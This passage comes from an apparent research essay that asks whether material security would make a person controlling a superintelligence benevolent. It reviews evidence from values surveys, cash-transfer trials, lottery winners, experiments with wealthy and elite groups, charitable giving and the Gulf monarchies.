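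Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance*, called the problem overstated. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of their key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, acknowledged that the critics face a real difficulty, because the usual methods cannot test the quality of an index whose parts need not correlate.

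Both sides may be partly right, but Welzel and Inglehart's defence implies that the index could describe a culture well and still be a poor guide to a single ruler. Sokolov quotes them as wanting to capture patterns that emerge "first and foremost—and sometimes solely—at the group level". The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index* entry similarly describes the index as a measure of a national culture.

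### Values that diverge or go backwards

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), the study of 76 countries that Hanson summarised, found that countries' values grew further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, though neighbouring countries grew more alike. If security makes people more emancipative, countries should instead become more alike as poor ones catch up.

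Emancipative scores have risen very little in less free countries. Among countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" in 1995, and that have survey data spanning at least 15 years, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.36. The score rose from 0.33 to 0.40 in Vietnam, which became much richer, and from 0.30 to 0.31 in Zimbabwe, which did not. Welzel's theory would predict this difference, but two countries are too few to confirm it.

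Defenders of the theory can say that values lag behind wealth by a generation, because they change mostly as younger generations replace older ones. Welzel also expects late starters to catch up. He traces the West's early lead to cool, rainy climates with navigable water, which gave ordinary people more independence. He thinks globalisation has begun to spread emancipative values beyond those regions, but the divergence up to 2022 gives little sign of catching up. If Western history is part of the explanation, a controller from elsewhere might respond to security quite differently.

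Economic collapse can also reverse the usual changes in values. Inglehart and Welzel give as examples Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and the Soviet successor states in the 1990s. Inglehart and Norris apply the same idea to rich democracies today. In their view, falling real incomes, less secure jobs and rising inequality have made many people feel less safe, and large-scale immigration has added to the anxiety. They argue that older and less secure voters then turn to authoritarian parties hostile to foreigners.

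Inglehart and Norris acknowledge that income and unemployment are surprisingly weak predictors of who votes for such parties, which is awkward for this account. Opinions about immigration and cultural change predict the vote better. To reconcile these findings with their account, Inglehart and Norris argue that a reaction against cultural change explains who supports these parties, while declining security explains why support has grown. This may be right, but it relies on a general mood of insecurity that individual circumstances do not capture well.

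For a controller, the reaction against cultural change may be the more worrying half. A retired man with a paid-off house and a good pension can still feel that he is losing his country, and more money won't change that. A controller who ruled for 50 years would see the population's language, religion and manners become unfamiliar and, unlike the pensioner, would have the power to stop the change.

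### Does the effect level off?

A controller would be far richer than anyone in the surveys, so it matters whether the effect of wealth continues at the top of the range. The best clue is in Inglehart and Welzel's comparison of all available societies with the high-income ones alone, where income per person ran from $13,500 to $65,000 in 2002:

| Correlation of self-expression values with | All societies | High-income societies |
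|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Internet use | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Human Development Index (income, schooling and life expectancy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vanhanen's Index of Power Resources | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Among the 29 rich societies with income figures, income accounts for about 18% of the differences in values, down from about 66% in the wider set of societies. A correlation usually falls when a researcher narrows the range of the data, so this drop alone does not show that the effect of income levels off. For example, height predicts weight less well among professional basketball players than among people in general, even if each extra centimetre adds just as much weight. Inglehart and Welzel made the comparison to defend their data from poor countries and did not test whether the effect levels off.

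The narrower range of incomes is probably not the whole explanation. Rich societies still cover about four fifths of the full range in dollars, though a few very rich countries may account for much of that. The other rows also show that a correlation need not collapse without the poor countries. The correlation with human development is as strong among rich societies as among all societies. Above a comfortable level, money seems to matter less, while differences in schooling and health still go with differences in values.

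The last row may be the most relevant to a ruler. The political scientist Tatu Vanhanen designed his index to measure how *widely* a society spreads education, land and other economic resources among its people. The index's link with self-expression values stays strong among rich countries. This fits Welzel's solidarity thesis and suggests that having many people with means of their own still matters at high incomes. A controller might give everybody food, schooling and medicine, but would not share command of the superintelligence, which is the decisive resource.

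## Adults given money, and adults put under threat

From 2020 to 2023, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month, tax-free and without conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum were chosen at random. A trial like this can show how money affects adults, whereas a comparison between rich and poor countries cannot show how security affects people who have already grown up. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payments hardly changed recipients' political attitudes.

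### A thousand dollars a month

Participants in OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* were aged 21 to 40, lived in 19 counties of Illinois and Texas, and had household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income was $29,991 a year when they joined, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on spending. The larger payment was $950 a month more than the smaller one, a difference equal to about 38% of that income.

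The trial's analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, describes how the researchers chose who would receive the $1,000. They sorted most participants into groups of three people who matched closely on income, ethnicity and several dozen other characteristics, then picked one person from each group at random. Recruiters had promised everyone only "$50 or more", so people who weren't picked had little reason to feel they had lost out and stop answering surveys.

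Many of the planned questions overlap with the research on emancipative values. Four, from the World Values Survey, measured opinions of democracy, army rule, rule by experts, and a strong leader who does not have to bother with elections. Others covered same-sex marriage, abortion, immigration, trust in other people, and whether men make better business leaders. A short scale of authoritarian aggression included items such as whether strong punishments are necessary to send a message.

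Broockman and colleagues report that political preferences, trust in government, hostility between parties and support for democracy largely stayed the same. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political and social attitudes, recipients felt about 2 points warmer towards other racial groups on a scale from 0 to 100. But they also felt warmer towards their own racial group and towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. The researchers suspect that people in a good mood rate everything a little higher.

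There was also some evidence that recipients, who had been given $36,000 without working for it, came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government help.

The trial was large enough to detect fairly small changes. Researchers usually express such changes in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. With groups of 1,000 and 2,000, a simple comparison has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations (√(1/1000 + 1/2000) ≈ 0.039), which gives it a good chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.11. For men's height, that would be less than a centimetre. Adjusting for people's earlier answers should help the trial detect smaller differences, while dropouts and the large number of outcomes make this harder.

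Recipients spent $22 a month more on other people than the comparison group did, a 26% increase, counting gifts, loans, donations and alimony. One recipient, Zelda, had borrowed from her sister-in-law when the electricity was cut off. After the payments began, her relatives borrowed from her, and she told them not to worry about it.

Recipients seem to have given more because they could afford to, rather than because they cared more about others. If the extra $22 a month was a 26% increase, the comparison group spent about $85 a month on others, or 3.4% of the average household income at enrolment. The $22 was 2.3% of the extra $950 that recipients got. Incomes changed during the trial, so the comparison is rough, but recipients don't seem to have given away a larger share of the new money than people already gave of their existing income. Someone whose concern for others had grown would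 presumably have given a larger share.

*Scientists' political behaviors are not driven by individual-level government benefits* compared 408 winners and non-winners of an American graduate research fellowship and found the winners no more willing to donate in an experiment. This is weaker evidence than the cash trial because selection committees do not award fellowships at random.

### How much change should anyone have expected?

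A null result counts against a theory only if the theory predicted a change large enough to detect. Neither the scarcity hypothesis nor the socialization hypothesis predicts how large a change $950 a month should produce, but a rough estimate is possible.

Suppose a country 30 times as rich as another scores 0.3 higher on Welzel's index of emancipative values, and equal percentage rises in income have equal effects. On a log scale, a 38% rise in income is about a tenth of a thirtyfold rise (log 1.38 / log 30 ≈ 0.09), so it should add about 0.03 to the score. Individual scores have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.17, judging by how many people score between 0.2 and 0.6. The predicted change is about 0.17 standard deviations, which the trial should have detected.

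But this prediction treats the entire gap between countries as an effect of adults' own incomes. Inglehart attributes much of the gap to childhood, and some of it must come from schools, laws and neighbours. If adults' own incomes explained only a third of the gap, the predicted change would be below 0.06, and the trial could easily have missed it. So the null result is good evidence only against a quick, large response to money.

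A small effect might still matter for a controller, who would gain far more than $950 a month. If every 38% rise in income added 0.06 standard deviations, a thousandfold rise would add more than one standard deviation. This calculation assumes the effect stays as strong among people who are already very rich. There is some reason to doubt that, because the link between income and values is weaker among rich countries.

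A more serious problem is that the payments may not have made people feel secure for long. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found "large but short-lived" improvements in stress and in access to food. The improvement in mental health was gone by the second year. A companion paper in *New Research*, Miller's list of working papers, found almost no effect on net worth, because recipients' debts rose along with their savings. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years. Many were therefore richer for a while without becoming much more secure in Inglehart's sense.

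A Finnish pilot may have come closer to changing security itself. It gave 2,000 unemployed people an unconditional €560 a month for two years in place of their ordinary benefits, which probably changed the certainty of their income more than the amount. Recipients reported less stress, more trust and more confidence in their future. This is the most encouraging result of the cash experiments, but few people answered the survey, and a change in the benefit rules midway affected the comparison group more than the recipients.

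The American researchers also enrolled no more than two households per census block, so that recipients would rarely meet. The study therefore could not detect whether people become more tolerant because everyone around them is becoming safer too. This weakens it as a test of Inglehart's theory, which is about populations, but matters much less for a controller, whose security would not be shared by others either.

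### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes can be much larger than the trial's payments, and winners keep them. Studying winners also avoids the main problem with comparing rich and poor people, who usually differ in upbringing, education and ambition as well as money. Among winners with the same kind of ticket, only luck determines the size of the prize.

Some winners of the Swedish scratch card Triss appear on a daily television show, where they scratch another ticket to learn whether they have won $7,000, $700,000 or something in between. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) compared winners who played in the same year under the same prize plan. For a second lottery, it matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets that month. Without this matching, the comparison might have confused the effect of winning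 with the character of people who buy many tickets.

In 2016, Sweden's national statistics agency sent a questionnaire to these players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. The questionnaire did not mention lotteries, and 69% of the players replied. The 3,362 respondents had won $277 million in total. A positive number in the table means that winners moved to the right or towards a view convenient for the rich. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

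| Attitude | Change per $100,000 won, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on capital | 0.044 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| A smaller public sector | 0.009 | -0.024 to 0.042 |
| Less redistribution | -0.001 | -0.032 to 0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the right | 0.022 | -0.007 to 0.051 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | -0.028 | -0.063 to 0.007 |
| Laxer moral values | 0.005 | -0.024 to 0.034 |

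The only statistically reliable change was that winners disliked taxes on wealth, property and inheritance more than otherwise similar people did. The moral questions, adapted from the World Values Survey, asked how defensible various kinds of behaviour are. Brännlund and colleagues wanted to know whether new wealth makes people more indulgent towards their own vices, and they found no sign that it does. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also found no change in attitudes to immigration, which are closely related to the tolerance in Inglehart's theory.

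If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, the range for moral values would widen to -0.24 to 0.34 for a prize of $1 million, so a moderate change in either direction is still possible.

Studies in other countries found similar effects on views about taxes, but their other results were less consistent. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) is based on interviews with 342 lottery winners in an eastern American state. Bigger winners were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views of inequality and social insurance hardly differed. *Does money make people right-wing and inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) compares British people's views before and after a lottery win. Winners tended to switch towards a right-wing party and become less egalitarian, with larger shifts after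 larger wins. The effect was strongest among men. The prizes went up to only £200,000, according to *Money makes people right-wing and inegalitarian* (Dunn, 2014), the university's summary of the research.

All three teams mention self-interest as an explanation. Nobody could tax a controller, so the self-interested motive to oppose taxes would disappear. But winners seem to have become more attached to rules that protect what they had just gained. A controller gains control, and a controller who became similarly protective of it would want fewer courts and elections, however relaxed they were about money.

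The lottery studies are a better test of security than the American trial because the benefits lasted. Swedish winners spent their prizes over decades and were still happier with their finances more than ten years later. Earlier research on Swedish players found that winners used fewer mental health drugs, especially for anxiety. Yet years of feeling safer did not measurably change their moral views, and married winners kept most of the money for themselves. Swedes could already rely on public health care and a welfare state, so a prize relieved less fear than it might have elsewhere. Most plausible controllers would also already have basic security.

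Money may affect children more than adults, though the evidence here is about voting, which is very different from kindness. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examined families who received regular payments from a casino on a Native American reservation. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, but children from the poorer families voted more as adults. This fits the idea that childhood matters most. In Sweden, however, parents' lottery wins had no detectable effect on whether their children voted, perhaps because few of those children had been poor.

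### Adults who became less safe

If security makes adults more tolerant, taking it away should make them less tolerant. Researchers can't impoverish or frighten people for years, so the evidence on this comes from events that nobody randomised.

*The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values* (Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey of people across Britain to compare areas by how badly Chinese imports had hit local industry. People in the harder-hit areas held more authoritarian values. The difference was mainly in authoritarian aggression, or support for treating rule-breakers harshly, which the American cash trial also set out to measure. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues suggest that people whose plans have been frustrated become more punitive. But they surveyed people after the damage, and some of the more liberal residents may have moved away from declining towns, which would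 have made those places more authoritarian without anyone changing their mind.

Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) followed Australian adults from before Covid-19 into the pandemic. Early in the pandemic, they put more weight on safety and order and less on independence and excitement. In Schwartz's scheme, this is a shift from openness towards conservation. It went in the direction Inglehart would predict and took months rather than a generation. It does not by itself show that people cared less about others.

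Ukraine fits the theory only in part. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in the president rose from 27% in December 2021 to 84% a year later, after the full-scale Russian invasion, as expected if frightened people unite behind a leader. But it also found that 38% of Ukrainians had a negative view of gay, bisexual and transgender people in May 2022, down from about 60% in 2016. Much of that fall may have come before the invasion, and pollsters could not properly sample occupied areas or the millions who had fled. Even so, on a simple reading of the theory, people facing missile attacks should have become less tolerant of minorities. One possible reason they did not is that Russia's government was hostile to gay rights, which made tolerance a way of being unlike Russia. Some Ukrainians also knew that gay soldiers were defending them.

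Threats seem to change adults' attitudes more readily than money does, though the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare. A war or a pandemic changes the news, the law and everyday conversation, while a monthly payment changes one household's budget. OpenResearch offers another explanation, that economic shocks change people's politics when they can blame or thank a government. A factory worker can blame ministers for a closure, but the $1,000 payments came from a charity, so recipients had no government to thank.

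If the asymmetry is real, it weakens the claim about controllers. The end of fear might only restore whatever concern for others a ruler had before, as food presumably would have done for Inglehart's half-starved volunteer. A ruler who had never cared about others might not start to. Calm might also be easy to lose. After 20 years without a serious threat, a controller could still react badly to a single report of sabotage, even a false one.

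## Wealthy and highly educated elites

The people most likely to control a superintelligence, such as heads of state and heads of AI companies, have been materially secure for years. If material security makes people benevolent, it should already have had that effect on them and on rich people generally.

### The security that likely controllers already have

The head of a large AI company is in no danger of going hungry or losing a home. Controlling a superintelligence would make this person much richer but hardly any safer from poverty, so any effect of material security on their values has mostly happened already. Once in control, they would presumably care about other people about as much as they do now. Expecting them to care more would require a reason other than material security.

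Not all likely controllers were secure as children, which matters if Inglehart is right that childhood security shapes adult values. Xi Jinping was the son of a senior official, but he spent years of his youth labouring in a village after the party purged his father. Still, many powerful people are wealthy. About two thirds of US House members are millionaires, according to research cited in Cohn, Jessen and colleagues' *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019).

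One reply is that powerful people do not feel safe. A president may face prosecution after leaving office, and a dictator may be executed. A chief executive can suddenly lose the job or see a competitor build a superintelligence first. Controlling a superintelligence would end all of these worries, so perhaps nobody has yet seen how powerful people behave without such threats.

This is a reasonable reply, but it loses most of the support that the surveys seemed to offer. The World Values Survey compares people who differ in their exposure to poverty, disease and war. A billionaire's fear of coming second is a fear about rank, and comparing Swedes with Zimbabweans doesn't show what happens when that fear ends. A dictator who expects to be shot is closer to what Inglehart had in mind, so the reply keeps some connection with the theory in his case. The best evidence about him, though, comes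 from research on secure and insecure power, which a later section covers.

A ruler may also still fear losing status after the last rival is gone. The power to stop anyone from taking over would not make people's admiration sincere, and the ruler might reasonably suspect that all the praise came from fear.

The reply also implies that rich people without serious rivals should be unusually benevolent. Someone who inherited a fortune and has no company to defend is about as safe as anyone. Surveys of the wealthy include some people fairly close to this description.

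### How rich Americans divide other people's money

Rich people are hard to survey because there are few of them and they rarely answer questionnaires. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed a small sample of very wealthy people around Chicago. The respondents were much less willing than the general public to have the government reduce income differences.

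Rich people's opinions about taxes are a poor measure of their concern for others, because they would be paying those taxes. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, avoided this problem by having rich people divide money between two strangers. In the 2019 version of the paper, they compared 465 Americans in roughly the top 5% by income or wealth (household income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets) with 417 from the other 95%.

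For each respondent, the researchers hired two online workers, who spent five minutes correcting a list of identification numbers. One worker then got $6 and the other got nothing beyond a $1 fee. The respondent could move any whole number of dollars from the first worker to the second, at no cost to themselves, and the workers received the resulting amounts. Moving 50% would make the two workers equal. Some respondents learned that a random draw had picked the winner, and others that the better worker had won. A third group learned that the better score had won, but that each worker's score had a 20% chance of being set to zero.

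| How the $6 was first awarded | Share moved by the richest 5% | Share moved by the other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| By performance, with some bad luck | 27.4% | 32.9% |
| By performance | 23.8% | 26.3% |

The rich redistributed less money in every case, though the difference in the last row is small enough that it could be due to chance. When the winner was chosen at random, 25% of the rich left the unlucky worker with nothing, compared with 12% of everyone else.

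The gap is real but modest. When luck decided who got the money, the rich moved an average of $2.19 to the unlucky worker and the others moved $2.56, and 70% of the rich split the money evenly. Those who left the money with the winner may not have been indifferent, since some people think the winner of a fair draw is entitled to the prize, but the unlucky worker ends up with the same amount either way. A controller who held that view could leave some subjects with very little even if equality required no sacrifice from the controller.

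People who had grown up in rich households divided the money much as the average American did. The gap between rich and non-rich came largely from people who had become rich, especially through their own business or investments. Cohn and colleagues estimate that climbing four tenths of the way up the income ladder was associated with a difference about half as large as the total gap. One of the researchers, quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, said this contradicts the idea that people with humble beginnings will sympathise with more equal incomes.

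This result partly supports Inglehart's view that childhood matters most, because people who were secure as children accepted less inequality than people who became secure later. But those who grew up rich were no more egalitarian than average, and they should have been if more security always meant more concern for the unlucky. Many of them were presumably lawyers, doctors and managers with ordinary careers to worry about, so they are only a rough match for a person with no rivals.

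Business students at a leading university tolerated even more inequality. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 271 MBA students at Cornell. They did so during compulsory classes, so that the sample was not limited to people who like taking part in experiments. When luck had decided the winner, the students left an average gap between the two workers equal to 43% of the money, compared with 29% for the American public in pooled data from four earlier studies. When performance had decided the winner, the average gaps were much closer, at 61% for the students and 57% for the public.

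Preuss and colleagues also ran a version in which each dollar taken from the lucky worker gave the other only 50 cents. The students then left a gap about 21 percentage points wider between the workers, whereas representative samples of Americans hardly respond to such a cost. It is reasonable to care about waste, and a ruler who ignored it could do great harm. But if a superintelligence made redistribution almost free, someone with these views would probably redistribute more because generosity had become cheaper.

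### Technology founders

The surveys so far suggest that rich people want less redistribution than the public does. Rich people are also often stereotyped as liberal about private life. Technology founders, a group that includes several heads of AI companies, fit that stereotype but do not want less redistribution than the public.

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed founders and chief executives in February 2017, drawing names at random from a database of technology companies. Of those contacted, 691 (16%) replied, and the analysis used the 603 who were US citizens or residents. The typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million from investors. Most respondents were worth over $1 million, though few can have been anywhere near as rich as the head of a leading AI company. The researchers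 also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

On private freedoms the founders were about as liberal as people get:

- 96% supported same-sex marriage.
- 79% saw abortion as a matter of personal choice.
- 67% opposed the death penalty.

The founders also supported redistribution, including from themselves. 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, 82% favoured universal health care even if it raised taxes, and 59% wanted more federal spending on the poor. Most were not libertarians, as only 24% said they would like to live in a society where the government provides nothing but defence and police. On trade agreements, 44% would put the well-being of people abroad ahead of Americans', a larger share than in any other group. This is some of the most encouraging evidence in the literature for anyone who expects a benevolent controller, because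 it suggests the founders care about people who can do nothing for them in return.

Although the founders supported redistribution, most opposed constraints on how they run their companies. About 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the general public. When Broockman and colleagues offered four combinations of regulation and redistribution, 60% of founders chose to tax the wealthy for social programmes while leaving business lightly regulated, compared with 35% of Democratic donors, 21% of Republican donors and 30% of millionaires in the public sample.

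Self-interest explains only part of this. Founders overwhelmingly thought it fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, but 96% also thought it fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, and most of the public disagreed. Founders were also nearly as keen to weaken public-sector unions as private-sector ones, though few of them would ever have to negotiate with a public-sector union. So they seem to believe sincerely that people who build things should be free to do so without interference.

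Of the four parts of Welzel's emancipative values, the founders would score very high on choice. They would probably score high on autonomy too, since Broockman and colleagues measured authoritarianism by asking about obedience and independence in children, and the founders scored very low on authoritarianism. Their answers on unions suggest they might score poorly on voice, which includes having more say at work. A controller with these views might give everybody a large income and freedom in their private lives, but see any institution that could overrule the controller as needless bureaucracy.

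The founders also gave these answers in the first weeks of Donald Trump's first term, when 75% of them said they had supported Hillary Clinton. Several well-known technology investors and executives, including Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, backed Trump in 2024. They were extremely rich throughout, so material security did not keep their politics from changing.

### Yale law students and the price of giving

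Experimenters study what people think is fair by asking them to divide money between two strangers. To measure how much people will give up themselves, experimenters use a *dictator game*, in which one participant divides a sum with another who has no say. Like a ruler who faces no threat, the first participant decides alone, but only for a few minutes and over a small sum.

In *The distributional preferences of an elite*, Fisman et al. had students at Yale Law School decide how much money to give another person, and changed the price of giving from one decision to the next. Suppose a student has $10. In one round each dollar given up brings the other person $2, and in another it brings only 50 cents. A student who wants equal payoffs gives up $3.33 in the first round, so that both end with $6.67, and $6.67 in the second, so that both end with $3.33. A student who cares more about the total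 gives up a lot in the first round and little in the second.

The researchers could therefore separate two traits by fitting a standard formula to each student's choices:

*U = [α × (own payoff)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's payoff)^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here α measures how much the student favours themselves. The student leans towards the largest total if ρ is positive and towards equality if ρ is negative. When ρ is 1, the ratio (1 − α)/α equals the weight *w* that a ruler gives to other people's welfare, so an α of 0.8 means a *w* of 0.25.

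The sample was 208 Yale law students tested in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared with three samples of other Americans, according to Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality*. The students were less fair-minded than the average American and cared much more about efficiency. According to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, 79.8% of them preferred a higher total to an equal division, against 49.8% in a comparison group. ABA Journal's *Study of Yale law students helps explain economic inequality, authors say* notes that the students overwhelmingly called themselves Democrats.

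So people's conduct can differ from their opinions. These students would have looked egalitarian in a survey of party loyalty or social attitudes, but most of them chose less equality than their fellow citizens did when money was at stake.

It is unclear how far to trust the comparison. Preuss and colleagues report that Nax and others failed to replicate it in 2021 and argued that the groups may have differed because the experimenters used slightly different procedures with each. Preuss and colleagues add that selfishness can look like a concern with efficiency under the formula, because a selfish person who gives nothing when giving is expensive can tell themselves that they are avoiding waste. In their own experiment, the students had no stake in the outcome, and business students were still unusually responsive to cost, so the finding about efficiency seems better supported than the one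 about selfishness.

### Are rich people less honest?

Psychologists have made the stronger claim that the rich are more likely to lie, cheat and push in. The best-known evidence is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, which Piff, Stancato and colleagues published in 2012. In two of its seven studies, observers at road crossings in the San Francisco Bay Area found that drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. In a laboratory study, people prompted to feel high in rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

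The evidence for this pattern has not held up well. Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated the two traffic studies in 2023 and did not find it. An expensive car is also an uncertain sign of its driver's wealth, and people who like to drive aggressively may spend more on cars. If the pattern were real, it would be a reason to expect bad behavior from controllers, who would rank higher than anyone.

Larger studies of giving suggest the opposite. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used large, nationally representative surveys and mostly found that people of higher class gave and volunteered more. Cohn and colleagues cite this study and several others of people who were actually rich, rather than students made to feel rich. None of these studies found that the rich were more selfish.

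The most useful of these studies for the case of a ruler took place in a Dutch city. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop delivered envelopes to rich and poor households as if by mistake, to see who would forward them to the addressee. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, and others contained a bank transfer card that only the addressee could use. Rich households returned more of the envelopes, so by a simple count they behaved better.

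Andreoni and his colleagues concluded that the rich behaved better because it was easier for them. Cash is worth more to someone who is short of it, and people under financial strain have less attention to spare for a stranger's post. After allowing for both factors, the researchers found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about the addressee.

This is generosity made easier by wealth, observed in ordinary people who did not know that anyone was watching. It is decent evidence that abundance improves conduct, and it counts equally against the ideas that wealth corrupts and that wealth makes people care more. The kindness in the experiment was also very small, requiring nothing from the rich household except a walk to the postbox.

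The studies suggest that the rich are about as honest and helpful in everyday life as other people. Piff's results seemed to show that high rank itself makes people behave worse. The failed traffic replications are a reason to doubt this, though they do not test the laboratory result about people made to feel superior. Nobody in these studies had power over the person they were helping or cheating.

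### Giving by the very rich

Rich people give away more money than poor people and, in some surveys, a larger share of their income. In Cohn and colleagues' 2019 paper, the richest 5% reported giving 6.5% of their income to charity, compared with 4.3% for everybody else. The rich also rated themselves as more willing to give to good causes without expecting anything back (8.8 versus 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 10). According to research cited in the paper, the wealthiest 10% of donors give about 90% of charitable dollars in the United States.

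All the survey figures are self-reported. Comparing donations as a share of income also makes people with large fortunes and small incomes, such as a retired investor who lives off savings, look more generous. American tax deductions make giving cheaper for people in high tax brackets than for those in lower ones.

Even an accurate figure of 6.5% would not show that the rich care more. A person on $300,000 who gives 6.5% donates $19,500 and is still very comfortable, while a person on $50,000 who gives 4.3% donates $2,150 and may notice the loss. If both had the same *w*, and so cared equally about others, the rich person should give a much larger share, because they can do much more good for the same drop in comfort. But 6.5% is not much larger than 4.3%.

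The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much concern for others a person shows by keeping a great fortune. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. On that assumption, a person who could help people who have $10,000 each, and who gave their welfare a weight *w* of 0.01, would keep giving until a dollar was worth 100 times as much to them as to the giver, which happens when the giver has $1 million left. A person who keeps $10 billion while such people remain in need is acting as if *w* were less than one in a million.

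That is surely too harsh as a measure of character. Many rich people doubt that charities spend money well, and some intend to give later. Well over 200 have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise started by Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett to give away most of their wealth during their lives or at death, though it is not legally binding. By the same calculation, an ordinary person in a rich country who has $100,000 in savings and gives none of it away is also acting as if *w* were below 0.1.

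A founder's fortune also consists mostly of shares in a company, and giving away the shares can mean giving away control of it. For the question about rulers, control matters more than the sums involved. A founder who has little interest in further luxuries may still keep billions in shares, with no other use for them, in order to decide who runs the firm. If goods were almost free, even a *w* of one in a million might be enough for a controller to make everybody comfortable, but not enough for the controller to hold an election.

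Philanthropy usually leaves the giver in charge. A donor to a private foundation chooses the cause, the trustees and the conditions, while the people who benefit have no right to the money and no vote on how to spend it. So a record of large gifts is fairly good evidence that someone would feed their subjects if they ruled, but weak evidence that they would let those subjects hold them accountable.

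### What wealth does, and who becomes wealthy

Wealth may cause the differences between rich people and everyone else, or people with certain values may be more likely to become wealthy. Only the first explanation would be a reason to expect security to change a controller.

Much of what sets technology founders' views apart seems to predate their wealth. Broockman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students were already liberal on most issues but less supportive of regulation than other educated Democrats, and noticeably less supportive than Stanford biology students. Few of the computer science students could have made their own fortunes yet, although they may have expected to.

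Cohn and colleagues' finding about self-made wealth is harder to interpret. Working their way up may convince people that those who stay poor could have done the same, though this fits poorly with the 2019 survey, in which the rich and the rest gave nearly identical answers about how much hard work matters for success compared with luck. Or people who are untroubled by unequal outcomes may be more willing to start a business. One survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The Swedish lottery winners got rich by luck alone, and their views hardly changed, which suggests that the kind of people who get rich, or the process of getting rich, matters more than having the money.

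Education can also change how elites treat other people's money. Yale Law School assigns first-term students to instructors at random, and Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, used this random assignment to compare students who had similar values on arrival. Those whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas put more emphasis on the total payoff in a later dictator game. A few months of classes seem to have changed adults' choices about real money, and the direction of the change depended on the instructor. Advisers might influence a controller in a similar way if the controller still listened to other people.

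Selection would be much stronger for a controller than for a law student or the founder of a small company, because a controller would have to win a long series of contests. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten contenders is ruthless, and that a ruthless contender is twice as likely as a scrupulous one to survive each round. The odds that a surviving contender is ruthless start at 1 to 9 and double every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 9, so there is a 78% chance that the winner is ruthless, even though nobody's character has changed.

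The doubling is an assumption, and the effect could be reversed. Contenders need engineers, investors and allies, who may prefer to work for somebody they trust. If trust decided the race, scrupulous contenders would have the advantage. Whether it does depends on the contest and on who can still leave a contender they dislike. Whichever type has the advantage, the winner becomes secure only after the contest is over.

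## The Gulf monarchies: wealth without emancipation

Oil and gas have made the six monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) rich within a lifetime. Their citizens mostly don't think like people in other rich countries, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people tolerant and keen on freedom. The rulers resemble a controller more closely than law students or company founders do, because they have been very rich since birth and hold political power.

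### Rich publics with traditional values

Kuwait's income per head is over $40,000, roughly the same as France's. Qatar's is about twice that, and Saudi Arabia's and Bahrain's are around $30,000. These averages include millions of low-paid migrant workers, so the typical citizen's income is higher.

The World Values Survey covered Saudi Arabia in 2003, in its fourth wave, and Qatar (2010), Kuwait (2014) and Bahrain (2014) in its sixth. On Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map of the sixth wave, the Gulf states sit among much poorer Muslim-majority countries, far from Western Europe on self-expression values. The Bahraini data are doubtful. Watson, Welander and colleagues (2017) examined them separately when checking for falsified interviews in *The MENA Report on Values and Social Norms*, and left Bahrain out of their twelve-country comparison.

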